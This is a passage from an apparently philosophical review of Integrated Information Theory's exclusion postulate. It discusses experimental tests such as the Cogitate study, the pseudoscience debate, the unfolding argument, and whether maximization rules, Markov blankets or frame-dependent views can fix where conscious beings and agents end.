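The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, distinguishes IIT's attempt to measure integrated information from its claim that conscious systems are the ones that have it. He offers evidence that the measure fails. If he is right, examples like Aaronson's may count only against the formula, and a better measure could still pick out the conscious systems.

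The exclusion postulate can be separated from φs in the same way, and most of the surprising results don't depend on it. The 117-unit computer as a whole has a φs of zero, so integration already rules it out, and allowing overlap wouldn't make it conscious. If overlap were allowed, the grid would still be conscious, and so would many of the smaller sets of gates inside it. The results for the computer and the grid come from the formula and from IIT's claim that every complex has some experience.

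That claim shows a limit of any rule that only compares scores. In almost any machine, some set of units will score highest. Comparing scores can show where a conscious being ends if there is one, but concluding that there is one takes another premise. A minimum score would remove the 24 specks of consciousness in the computer but not Aaronson's networks, since a large enough expander has more integrated information than any human brain. Ruling them out requires a different measure or a further condition, such as a requirement that the system do something with its information.

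Exclusion matters more when someone proposes that the program is conscious as well as the hardware. A functionalist could grant that a few gates have some minimal experience of their own and still hold that the simulated person, at a coarser level, is fully conscious. The exclusion postulate rules this out because it allows only one grain for the same matter. Even if the simulation formed an integrated set at its own level, it would not be conscious if some of the gates that carry it out had a higher φs. Mørch suggests banning overlap only within a single grain, which would loosen this restriction, but her added condition would still require the coarser level to have a higher φs than the finer ones. The functionalist therefore has to reject the ban on overlap between levels as well as the φs formula. It is easier to reject φs as a measure of consciousness while still believing that every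 conscious being has one definite boundary.

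## Can the rule be tested, and is the theory science?

A direct test of the exclusion postulate would have to show whether a person's consciousness ends where the set of neurons with the highest φs ends. Nobody can calculate φs for a brain, so experimenters have tested other parts of IIT. The results of those tests and the dispute over whether IIT is scientific both affect how much to trust the theory as a whole, but there is much less evidence about exclusion in particular.

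### The Cogitate experiment

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on the results that would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium organized one between IIT and global neuronal workspace theory, the version of workspace theory that gives a leading role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023). Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

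All 256 participants did the same task. A scanner tracked blood flow in the brains of 120, and sensors around the head measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw certain targets. In each block, two of the four categories were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could separate brain activity involved in seeing from activity involved in responding. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analyzed the data.

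| Question | IIT's prediction | Result | Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas reveal what a person sees? | The back of the cortex; adding the front doesn't help | As predicted | The prefrontal cortex does too | Yes for category, mostly no for orientation |
| What happens while a picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Yes for category, no for orientation | The prefrontal cortex responds at the start and the end | At the start only |
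| Which areas synchronize? | Category areas and early visual areas, for as long as the picture lasts | Only briefly | Category areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Not on the planned measure, but on an exploratory one |

Using signals from electrodes at the back of the cortex, a computer program could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture lasted. Using signals from prefrontal electrodes, it was about 70% accurate, and only for a few tenths of a second. But even at the back, activity at only 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long a picture stayed on.

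IIT's most distinctive prediction was sustained synchrony. When someone sees a face, some units stand for its being a face and others for its contours and position. According to IIT, these units belong to one complex and have overlapping causes and effects. Tononi's side expected the overlap to make the units synchronize in the gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms. The electrodes instead showed synchrony that lasted less than 0.75 seconds, occurred at slower rhythms, and mostly reflected the brain's initial response to the picture. Ferrante and colleagues call the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT. They also note that many other theories share IIT's successful prediction about the back of the cortex.

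IIT's proponents concluded that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and that the prefrontal cortex isn't necessary. They suggested that the test had missed the sustained gamma synchrony they predicted because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, or because the synchrony occurs at slower rhythms. The first explanation is reasonable for the electrodes but doesn't cover the magnetic recordings, which also showed no sustained gamma synchrony. The proponents object that the regions chosen for analyzing the magnetic recordings mixed activated and deactivated areas. The second explanation changes the prediction, so it needs new data.

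The workspace theorists also published their own interpretation of the results, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes. They could point to the exploratory measure, which showed the prefrontal cortex linked to both face and object areas at about the predicted time. But they had no good explanation for why the prefrontal cortex stayed quiet when a picture disappeared, since the participants' experience clearly changed at that moment. SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness* quotes Anil Seth as saying that no single experiment could decisively refute either theory because the two differ too much in their assumptions and aims.

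Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. The experiment tested a guess about where φs is highest, not exclusion's claim that the set with the highest φs is the conscious one. The guess was based on anatomy, because much of the back of the cortex is wired like a dense grid, which should give it a high φs, while much of the prefrontal cortex looks more like a patchwork of separate columns. If a later experiment found that some prefrontal region contributes to experience, IIT's proponents could conclude that the complex includes it. They have already said that this may be true of some prefrontal regions.

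Decoding is also weak evidence that a brain region belongs to the complex. An analyst could learn a lot about what someone sees from signals in the optic nerve, which few people think is part of the conscious set. IIT's proponents treated the decoding prediction as less critical for a similar reason, since it concerns what an outside observer can learn.

The Cogitate data did not include recordings from single neurons, which are easier to make in animals. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out experiments on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The team includes Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, a leading supporter of workspace theory.

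### Evidence from sleep and anesthesia

Other evidence concerns whether a person is conscious at all. Experimenters stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse from outside the skull and record the electrical response. According to *Consciousness*, a conscious person's response is widespread and varied, which Tononi and Koch interpret as signs of integration and information. In deep sleep and under some anesthetics, the response becomes much simpler. The perturbational complexity index expresses this difference as a single number. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, says the index is moving toward clinical use.

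The perturbational complexity index is probably the best practical result of research inspired by IIT, and it supports the view that integration matters for consciousness. It does not test exclusion, because it measures the complexity of the cortex's response to stimulation without comparing overlapping sets of neurons or determining which of them is conscious. A theory that allowed every integrated set to be conscious could use the same index.

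### The charge of pseudoscience

The first Cogitate results, presented in New York in 2023, led to a public quarrel. According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the neuroscientist Megan Peters was angry that reporters called IIT "leading" or "well-established" and ignored dozens of other theories. Her former mentor Hakwan Lau began drafting a protest. In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

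The letter was more qualified than the label "pseudoscience" suggests. In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), the signers say there is no consensus that IIT lacks intellectual merit. They worry that a theory with such sweeping implications could influence the care of coma patients, the regulation of AI, research on organoids and the debate about abortion. According to The New York Times (2025), they also objected that the Cogitate experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of the theory. Ferrante and colleagues largely agree, but they say the same is true of workspace theory.

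The two sides continued the argument in *Nature Neuroscience*. Writing for the critics in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call a theory unscientific if no possible experiment could test its core claims, and they argue that this is true of IIT. In their view, successful predictions about the back of the cortex don't help, because someone could accept them and still reject everything distinctive about IIT.

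In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues answer the charge of pseudoscience by saying that IIT accounts for consciousness in "objective, testable terms" and that researchers have developed its concepts, mathematics and experiments for decades. They see a clash between computational functionalism, which begins with what a system does, and IIT, which begins with experience. In their view, the charge shows that the functionalist approach is in crisis.

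Neither standard settles the status of exclusion. Scientists often accept principles they can't test in isolation. Newton's laws predict a planet's path only with further assumptions about which bodies are pulling on it, and astronomers test the laws and the assumptions together. So the critics would have to show that exclusion makes no difference to any prediction even when combined with the rest of IIT. The proponents would have to name an observation they would expect if exclusion is true but not if it is false, and a long record of mathematical work doesn't provide one.

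Erik Hoel, who had worked with Tononi's group on macro units, thought the letter was a mistake. In *No theory of consciousness is scientific*, he argued that no theory of consciousness is currently testable, so by a strict standard IIT's rivals are no more scientific than IIT. He thus defends IIT against being singled out but concedes the critics' main point.

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen make a more practical complaint in *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*, published in *Neuron* in October 2026. Goodale is a former president of the field's main scientific association and Owen is its president-elect. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, quotes their view that supporters of such theories can explain away almost any result: "Negative findings become 'implementation problems,' contradictory data become 'boundary conditions'".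 Their example of real progress is Owen's discovery that a patient in a vegetative state could imagine playing tennis when asked, with the same brain response as healthy people, which no grand theory had predicted.

The response to the missing gamma synchrony fits their description, since IIT's proponents blamed the electrodes and the choice of rhythm. Ferrante and colleagues used a more forgiving standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He allowed scientists to protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes lead to new predictions that prove correct. By that standard, IIT's proponents may move the predicted synchrony to slower rhythms if they then find it there. The perturbational complexity index also counts somewhat against Goodale and Owen, because researchers close to IIT developed it and doctors could use it to look for hidden awareness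 in the kind of patient Owen studied.

### The unfolding argument

The case for calling IIT untestable rests mainly on an argument that Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. It concerns two kinds of network. In a recurrent network, signals can return to the units that sent them. In a feedforward network, signals travel in one direction only, so the whole has a φs of zero. The argument runs as follows:

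1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or otherwise do.
2. For every recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment that relies on reports can therefore tell the two networks apart.
4. Looking inside them doesn't help, because researchers are still trying to find out which internal features go with consciousness.
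5. So a theory on which only the recurrent network is conscious is either false or untestable.

A and B, the pair of units that copy each other, illustrate the second step. Suppose an experimenter sets them to some state and reads them three time steps later. The experimenter can replace the pair with four layers of two units each. The first layer holds the starting state, and each later layer copies the one before it the way A and B copied each other. After three time steps, the last layer shows what A and B would have shown. Under the 2023 formula, the original pair has a φs of 2. In the layered network, no layer affects an earlier one, so no set of units has a φs above zero.

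This procedure, called unfolding, needs a new copy of the network for every time step. Unfolding one second of activity in a brain of 86 billion neurons, in one-millisecond steps, would take about 86 trillion units. Nobody could build that, but the argument only needs it to be possible in principle. The unfolded brain would report seeing a sunset whenever the ordinary brain would, but IIT implies that it would experience nothing.

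In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), Hanson and Walker designed two circuits for controlling a tollbooth. Both have three bits of memory and go through eight states in the same order, but one has a Φ above zero and the other has a Φ of zero. If researchers judge consciousness by what the circuits do, they have to judge both alike, so IIT's prediction is wrong for at least one. If they instead judge by the internal wiring, they are assuming IIT's own criterion, and the test can't show that the theory is wrong.

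The same reasoning applies to the number of conscious beings. An experiment that measured only the counting could never confirm that one of the two-unit counters contains one conscious being and the other contains two. The boundary is therefore at least as hard to test as the presence of consciousness.

### Replies to the argument

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the unfolding argument assumes something close to behaviorism, the view that psychology should study only behavior. Researchers trust a person who says "I see red" because each researcher knows from their own case that such words go with an experience, and other people have similar brains. On this reply, researchers develop and test a theory in humans and then extend it to other systems as the best explanation of what they found. The unfolded brain's report isn't evidence against IIT, because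 nobody has a reason to trust it.

This reply works well for humans, because IIT can still be tested in living brains, where a change in wiring usually changes reports too. But it leaves no direct test of the theory's claims about computers and grids of logic gates.

Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized it in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). They describe a test as a comparison between two things, the experience that a theory predicts from data about the brain and the experience that researchers infer from a report. If the theory predicts that someone sees a cat and the person reports a dog, the theory has failed. Kleiner and Hoel then consider two extreme cases:

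- If the predictions and the reports can vary independently, someone could change the inside of a system without changing its reports. The prediction would change and the inferred experience would not, so at least one of the two predictions would be wrong. Almost any theory that makes informative predictions then fails.
- If the predictions depend entirely on the reports, they can never disagree, and no experiment could refute the theory.

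Workspace theory also has a problem if different machinery can replace the workspace and produce the same reports. A theory that identified consciousness with reporting would avoid the first problem but not the second. The unfolding argument is therefore no special reason to prefer IIT's main rivals, though it remains a problem for IIT.

Hoel later used these constraints to choose between theories. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), he argues that language models are close to simpler systems with the same inputs and outputs, such as an enormous lookup table. In his view, a testable, nontrivial theory can't count these simpler systems as conscious, so it can't count language models as conscious either. He thinks theories based on continual learning can meet the constraints, because a brain that keeps learning doesn't have one fixed relation between inputs and outputs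 for a substitute to copy.

IIT would reach a similar conclusion about language models on ordinary hardware, but Hoel's argument doesn't support IIT. He rules out theories partly by requiring that the verdict stay the same when a system is replaced by a substitute with the same behavior, and IIT gives different verdicts for such substitutes. His argument also assumes that the true theory of consciousness must be testable in this sense. That is a reasonable demand of a science, but the truth about consciousness might not meet it.

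### Is the highest-scoring set the conscious one?

Some evidence is relevant to the claim that the highest-scoring set is the conscious one, because different rules sometimes make different predictions about what a person experiences.

The closest thing to a test comes from damage to the cerebellum. If the largest integrated set were the conscious one, it would probably include the cerebellum, so severe damage there should directly affect a person's experience. Reports from people with such damage count against the rule that the largest set is conscious. Exclusion can fit these reports, but so can a rule that uses a threshold or the maximum of a different measure.

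**Split-brain patients** have had the corpus callosum cut, usually to relieve epilepsy. *A little history goes a long way* describes how Roger Sperry, puzzled that the patients seemed so normal, studied cats and monkeys after the same operation. He also cut the optic chiasm, where fibers from the two eyes cross, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He could then train an animal with one eye covered and test it with the other eye covered. In human patients, a picture on the left side of the visual field reaches the right hemisphere. Patients may say they saw nothing while their left hand picks out the matching object.

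Many people conclude that these patients have two streams of consciousness, but this is disputed. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) points out that they seem to have a single, unified experience outside special tests. Each hemisphere can direct attention to either side of the visual field and can control both arms to some extent.

Even two streams of consciousness wouldn't necessarily support exclusion. If the operation leaves the two hemispheres together with zero φs, the integration postulate already explains why no experience spans both. Exclusion is needed only if the remaining connections below the cortex leave the whole with some φs, but less than each hemisphere has. Nobody knows which is the case. Mørch uses split brains to question whether consciousness is intrinsic, and that argument needs only the change in rank. A test of exclusion would also have to show that the set with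 lower φs has no experience.

A gradual loss of the connection would be a better test. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibers of the corpus callosum became steadily less effective, at some point a tiny further change would turn one experience into two. A theory on which unity comes in degrees would predict a gradual change instead. But the signals crossing between the hemispheres would be almost the same just before and just after the switch. The left hemisphere would still receive enough information to describe the left side of the scene, so the patient would probably keep describing it even if the theory were right and the speaking subject no longer saw it.

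Shuntaro Sasai and colleagues looked for a milder split in healthy people in 2016. *Neural Correlates of Simulated Driving While Performing a Secondary Task* summarizes the experiment. Thirteen men drove along a straight road in a simulator while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They listened to navigation instructions in one condition and to an unrelated radio show in the other. They performed equally well in both, but during the radio show the brain networks for driving and listening were less closely coupled, and the networks' activity showed less integrated information. The researchers suggested that an ordinary brain may sometimes support two separate streams, as a split brain may.

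This driving experiment is evidence about integration. The researchers used a stand-in measure to compare how well they could predict the two networks' joint activity when they treated the networks as a whole and when they didn't. They didn't search the rest of the brain for the set with the highest φs. The experiment also didn't show whether a driver had two experiences during the radio show, or one experience with more attention on the road or the radio at different moments.

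IIT's most unusual prediction about the brain concerns silent neurons. According to *Consciousness*, a neuron that happens not to be firing still contributes to experience, because it could have fired and that affects which past and future states are possible. If a drug or a light-based genetic technique prevents the same neuron from firing, it stops contributing, even though it is equally silent in both cases. On theories in which neurons contribute by sending signals, there is no obvious reason for the two cases to differ.

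An experimenter might silence a patch of visual cortex that was already inactive and ask whether the person's visual field changed. If the neurons in the patch would not have fired during the test anyway, the rest of the brain receives the same signals and the person gives the same report. If they would have fired, blocking them may change the report, but most theories predict that too. A changed report would therefore not distinguish IIT from those theories.

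The prediction is also about cause–effect power in general. The border does change, since a neuron that can't respond to anything drops out of the complex. But a version of IIT that allowed conscious sets to overlap would make the same prediction, so even a clear positive result would leave exclusion untested.

A stronger experiment would move the border without silencing anything. Suppose researchers could estimate φs well enough to know that a certain region belongs to a person's complex, and could then weaken a few connections until a set without that region had a higher φs than the original complex. The region would still be active and partly integrated with the rest. Exclusion predicts that the region's contribution to the person's experience would disappear, however small the change in φs. If the person kept reporting what the region had contributed, the result would count against exclusion,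 provided that reports reflect what is in the complex.

IIT's proponents can't take that last assumption for granted. Even if evolution has made experience and reports go together in humans, as Marshall and colleagues suggest, an artificial change to the brain's wiring might separate them. To make exclusion testable, its defenders would have to say in advance when a person's report counts as evidence of their experience.

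### Can anyone test the ban on overlap?

Suppose that each hemisphere of a patient's brain has a φs of 3, and that the two together have a φs of 2. All other sets score less, and we can ignore them here. Three rules would then give these results:

| Rule | Conscious sets |
|---|---|
| The highest-scoring set, with no overlap | The left hemisphere and the right hemisphere |
| Every integrated set | The left hemisphere, the right hemisphere and both together |
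| The largest integrated set | Both together |

The third rule can be tested. It predicts a single experience that includes what each hemisphere sees, so a patient who sincerely denied seeing a picture that the right hemisphere had recognized would be evidence against it.

No such test distinguishes the first two rules. Under both, the left hemisphere has its own experience and talks about it. The second rule adds another subject, made of both hemispheres, which would have no speech of its own. The patient's neurons would produce the same words under either rule. Blackmon pointed out that introspection could not reveal an overlapping subject either.

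Cerullo's objection that exclusion is untestable therefore holds for the ban on overlap, and would hold even if researchers could calculate φs exactly. But the claim that overlapping subjects exist is untestable for the same reason, so the objection does not support critics who would allow overlap.

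## Could a maximization rule settle where an agent ends?

An agent is something that acts toward goals, such as a person looking for lunch or a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Saying where an agent ends means separating it from its surroundings and tools. The exclusion postulate suggests a way to do this, which is to score every set of units and take the highest scorer as the real whole. IIT uses this method to find conscious beings, and it isn't offered as a way to find agents. Still, the same rule might work for agents, or a similar rule with a different measure might.

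### Is the conscious whole also the agent?

Suppose Anna reaches for a cup. If IIT's proponents are right about the brain, her complex is a set of neurons mostly at the back of her cortex. It leaves out the muscles that move her arm, the cerebellum that smooths the movement, and much of the prefrontal cortex, which she needs for planning. When people ask who reached for the cup, they don't usually mean a part of Anna's cortex.

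Tononi and colleagues have a possible reply in *Only what exists can cause*, where they argue that people, not their neurons or atoms, are the true causes of their willed actions. On this view, an action starts in the complex, and the muscles are more like tools. But people do many purposeful things without consciously deciding to, such as changing gear on a familiar road. The reply also implies that Anna the agent stops existing whenever she sleeps without dreaming, although her brain still stores her plans for the next day.

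The match between complexes and agents is worse outside brains. An inert grid of XOR gates is a conscious whole under IIT but pursues nothing, so being a complex isn't enough to make something an agent. It isn't necessary either, since a robot could chase a ball using a controller whose signals run in one direction and whose φs is zero. A program on a conventional computer has no boundary of its own under IIT, even if it pursues a goal cleverly.

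A thermostat shows a more general difficulty. Suppose a heater and a room have two states each. The heater comes on if the room was cold, and the room is warm if the heater was on. They are wired like the two-unit counter that forms a single complex, so under the 2023 formula the heater and the room together have a φs of 2, and each alone has a φs of zero. The rule therefore selects the heater and the room together.

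Agents constantly affect their surroundings and respond to them, and two-way influence raises φs. In a real animal, though, the connections inside the brain are much denser and faster than the loop through the outside world, so a set inside the animal would probably have the highest φs. But the agent need not end where the densest wiring does. Albantakis and colleagues also treat everything outside a candidate as background. That makes sense for an experience, but interacting with the outside is a large part of what makes something an agent.

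### Integration as a measure of agency

Desmond and Huneman (2022), in *The integrated information theory of agency*, propose that measures of integrated information fit agency better than consciousness. It is hard to show that a quantity measured from outside captures what a being feels, whereas agency, as they define it, is a pattern that anyone can observe. In this pattern, a few goals connect many possible situations with many possible behaviors. A hungry fox might be in a barn, a wood or a garden, and it might dig, climb or wait, but the goal of getting food explains what it does in each place. Desmond and Huneman compare this structure to a bow tie, with the goals as the knot.

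Desmond and Huneman don't calculate anything, and φs would be a poor measure of the pattern they describe. If signals run only from the situation through the goals to the behavior, φs is zero. Even with some feedback, the goals are a bottleneck, and a cut there would probably do little damage for its size. Desmond and Huneman also see attributing agency as a way to make sense of complex behavior, not as a claim about what the world contains. If so, there is no reason to expect one correct boundary, because two descriptions with different boundaries might both explain the behavior well.

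In a 2014 study, Larissa Albantakis, Tononi and others tested the connection between integration and behavior in animats, simulated creatures controlled by small networks of logic gates. The animats evolved in a game similar to Tetris, where they had to catch or avoid falling blocks of different sizes. As they adapted, their networks' integrated information increased, and it increased more in environments that required more memory. Selection for good behavior can therefore favor integration, at least in networks with few sensors and units.

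A maximization rule doesn't always settle where an agent ends. Albantakis's 2018 essay *A Tale of Two Animats* compares two networks that evolved in the same simple block-catching environment and performed equally well. One was purely feedforward, and the other contained an integrated set of units. She concludes that only the integrated one is an autonomous entity, and that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what it is, not what it does. This is a reasonable account of having goals *for oneself*. But if an agent is anything that acts toward ends, both networks are agents, because both catch the blocks.

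The programmers also decided in advance where each animat ended by giving it a body with particular sensors and motors. Nothing in the network acts on a sensor that only the outside world can change, so that sensor can't belong to a complex within the network, and the complex is smaller than the animat.

### Integrated sets in a model of yeast

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017), Marshall, Kim and colleagues searched for borders in a model of a living cell without assuming where they were. The model represents nine proteins that control how fission yeast divides. Each protein is either present or absent, and its next state depends on which proteins activate or inhibit it. From the right starting state, the model reproduces the sequence of protein states in a real cell cycle.

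One protein, SK, sends signals to the others but receives none from them, so it can't belong to an integrated set. The other eight have 255 possible subsets. In the final state of the cycle, only five of these had a Φ above zero under IIT 3.0. Three of the five were local maxima, which scored higher than comparable sets around them.

| Set of proteins | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.431 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 | 0.090 |
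| Those three, plus Cdc2/13\*, Wee1 and Cdc25 | 0.001 |

The three-protein set is inside the six-protein set, which is inside the full network. Under the exclusion postulate, only the full network counts as a whole. But Marshall and colleagues also report the smaller sets as causally relevant subsystems, and they have some independent evidence for the set of three. When they fixed any one of those proteins in its final state, more starting states led to the normal end of the cycle. Fixing any other protein except SK had the opposite effect. A biologist has good reason to care about the three proteins even though they overlap a set with a higher score.

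The researchers also analyzed the network's "backbone", the smallest set of connections that reproduces the same cycle. The full network was a local maximum in all eight states they could analyze. The backbone as a whole was not integrated, and its largest integrated part, a set of six proteins, was a local maximum in only three of the eight. Only the full network has a stable border, although both produce the same cycle. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the full network is autonomous and the backbone is not.

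These results depend on the method. The program used the single-unit shortcut, so its values for Φ may be too high. The model's proteins are also deterministic, so under the 2025 formula every set of them scores zero at this grain.

The model also leaves out the cell membrane, which most people would consider the edge of a cell. Marshall and colleagues write that a larger model might place the membrane outside the causal border, as a helpful background condition. They say that finding "appropriate causal borders" in such a model would be strong evidence for their approach. That would be a real test only if biologists agreed beforehand on which borders are appropriate. If the method's users can accept a border whether or not it includes the membrane, the membrane's placement can't be evidence for or against the method.

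### Individuals that carry information into the future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, try to identify living individuals without relying on features such as membranes or reproduction. They imagine visitors to another planet who can take measurements but don't know what life there looks like. Their central idea is that an individual carries information from its past into its future. An analyst divides the measured variables into a system, S, and its environment, E, and then uses mutual information to find out how well their present states predict the system's next state. This gives three quantities:

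- **Organismal individuality**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next state.
- **Colonial individuality**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), is how much the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the state of the environment.
- **Environmental determination**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the state of the system.

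In the simplest case, a system and an environment have two states each, and all four combinations are equally likely at the start. The values are in bits.

| What the system does next | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches if the environment is on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last case, the organismal measure is zero, but the colonial measure is at its maximum. Krakauer and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because they want to detect different kinds of individual, including microbes that depend on a continual exchange with their surroundings. But anyone who wanted a single boundary would have to choose between the two measures. The first case shows that individuals in this sense need not be agents. A light switch that stays where someone left it gets the highest possible organismal score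 for a unit with two states, but it has no goals.

In an earlier version with the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) describe searching for a boundary by adding variables to the system as long as they improve the prediction of its future. If the system is an animal's muscles, adding its metabolism should help, but adding the limbs of a second animal probably won't.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that neither individuality measure can fall when the system grows. An analyst therefore can't use the measures to locate a precise border without also penalizing size. Suppose adding a variable improves the prediction by 0.3 bits. The new variable is part of the individual if the penalty is 0.2 bits per variable, but not if it is 0.4. Krakauer and colleagues don't propose a penalty, since they aim to offer several ways of looking at individuality, not to find the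 best division.

The ecologists' version in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* comes closer to a maximization rule. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts and if adding any other species makes the prediction worse. Adding species can never lower the score if the score is the plain number of bits, so this rule also needs a correction for size. The study also treats the total population of all species outside the group as the group's environment, and keeping those populations separate might identify different individuals.

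### Markov blankets

Markov blankets offer another way to draw a boundary, without using a maximum. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced them in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning with networks of probabilities. A Markov blanket separates the variables inside it from those outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside, or about the outside by looking inside.

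The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use these blankets to describe living things. Their standard example is a cell, whose interior and surroundings affect each other only through its membrane. They divide a blanket into sensory states, which the inside doesn't influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't influence. They argue that a system with such a blanket behaves as if it were gathering evidence about the world and acting to stay within the states it needs to survive.

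Markov blankets are common. In a line of ten dominoes, suppose each one usually falls if the one before it falls. Once we know whether the fifth domino fell, knowing whether the first four fell doesn't help us predict the last five. The fifth domino is therefore a blanket between the two groups, and every other domino except the two at the ends is a blanket in the same way. Nobody thinks that the first four dominoes are an agent, so picking out an agent's boundary takes some further rule.

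Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that Friston blankets exist, and that moving from one to the other requires philosophical assumptions that people who make the move rarely defend. In the domino example, suppose a gust of wind can knock over the third and eighth dominoes together. If the modeler adds the wind as a variable, the fifth domino alone is no longer a blanket.

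A defender could reply that a complete model of the world would settle which Markov blankets are real. Nobody has such a model, which is also the weakness in IIT's similar reply about grain, and even a complete model would contain many blankets.

### The view that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They work in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to achieve goals. They start from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which sets four conditions for being an agent, and argue that each condition requires such a choice.

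| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is an individual, distinct from its surroundings | A boundary | A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the world |
| It is the source of its actions | The variables in the causal model | The same causal test can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another |
| It has goals | What counts as a meaningful goal | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of setting 20° |
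| It adapts its behavior to those goals | Which changes in behavior count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

The stick example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Abel and colleagues also describe an example discussed by Nan Jiang, a program that learns with a neural network. Its boundary could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Jiang showed that this choice can change important quantities, including which behavior is best for the agent.

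The argument about goals rests on a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out goals from behavior. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, everything a system could do is equally good. Any behavior is therefore consistent with a goal that is indifferent to everything, and behavior alone can't show what a system is trying to achieve. Researchers can add a principle such as a preference for simple goals, but for Abel and colleagues, that is another choice. The whole argument is:

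1. A system has agency only if it meets all four conditions.
2. Whether it meets each condition depends on a choice that somebody has to make.
3. The choice is arbitrary, because it is independent of the system.
4. So whether the system has agency depends on those choices, which together make up a reference frame.

Abel and colleagues call this a philosophical argument and say they don't yet have a formal proof. Their support for the second premise is weaker than their conclusion. They claim that *nearly all* agents have several plausible boundaries, that *there exist* cases where the choice of variables matters, and that *many* systems are adaptive under one frame and not under another. A bird might still count as an agent under every reasonable frame, although calling it one would require adopting some frame first.

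The third premise matters most for a maximization rule. A boundary is arbitrary only if there is no good reason to prefer it to the others. Different boundaries give different scores, and the rule is meant to turn that difference into a reason to prefer one. So the existence of many plausible boundaries doesn't refute the rule. To show that the choice of boundary is arbitrary, a critic also has to show that the choice of *rule* is arbitrary.

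Depending on a frame is also different from depending on opinion. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it relative to the platform or to a passing car, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Abel and colleagues leave open which frames are better, but they mention that one could follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and prefer the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. That would be another maximization rule, for choosing among frames.

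An earlier method compares descriptions of a single system. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that something is an agent rather than a device that merely reacts. Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. To describe it as a device, an observer uses rules that give the next move from the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules if the device never errs. To describe it as an agent, the observer assumes that it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes.

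The observer then works out how likely the observed path is under each type of description, averaged over all the devices or all the goals. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{path} \mid \text{device})}$$

The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

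| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another, if agents can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents can't change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

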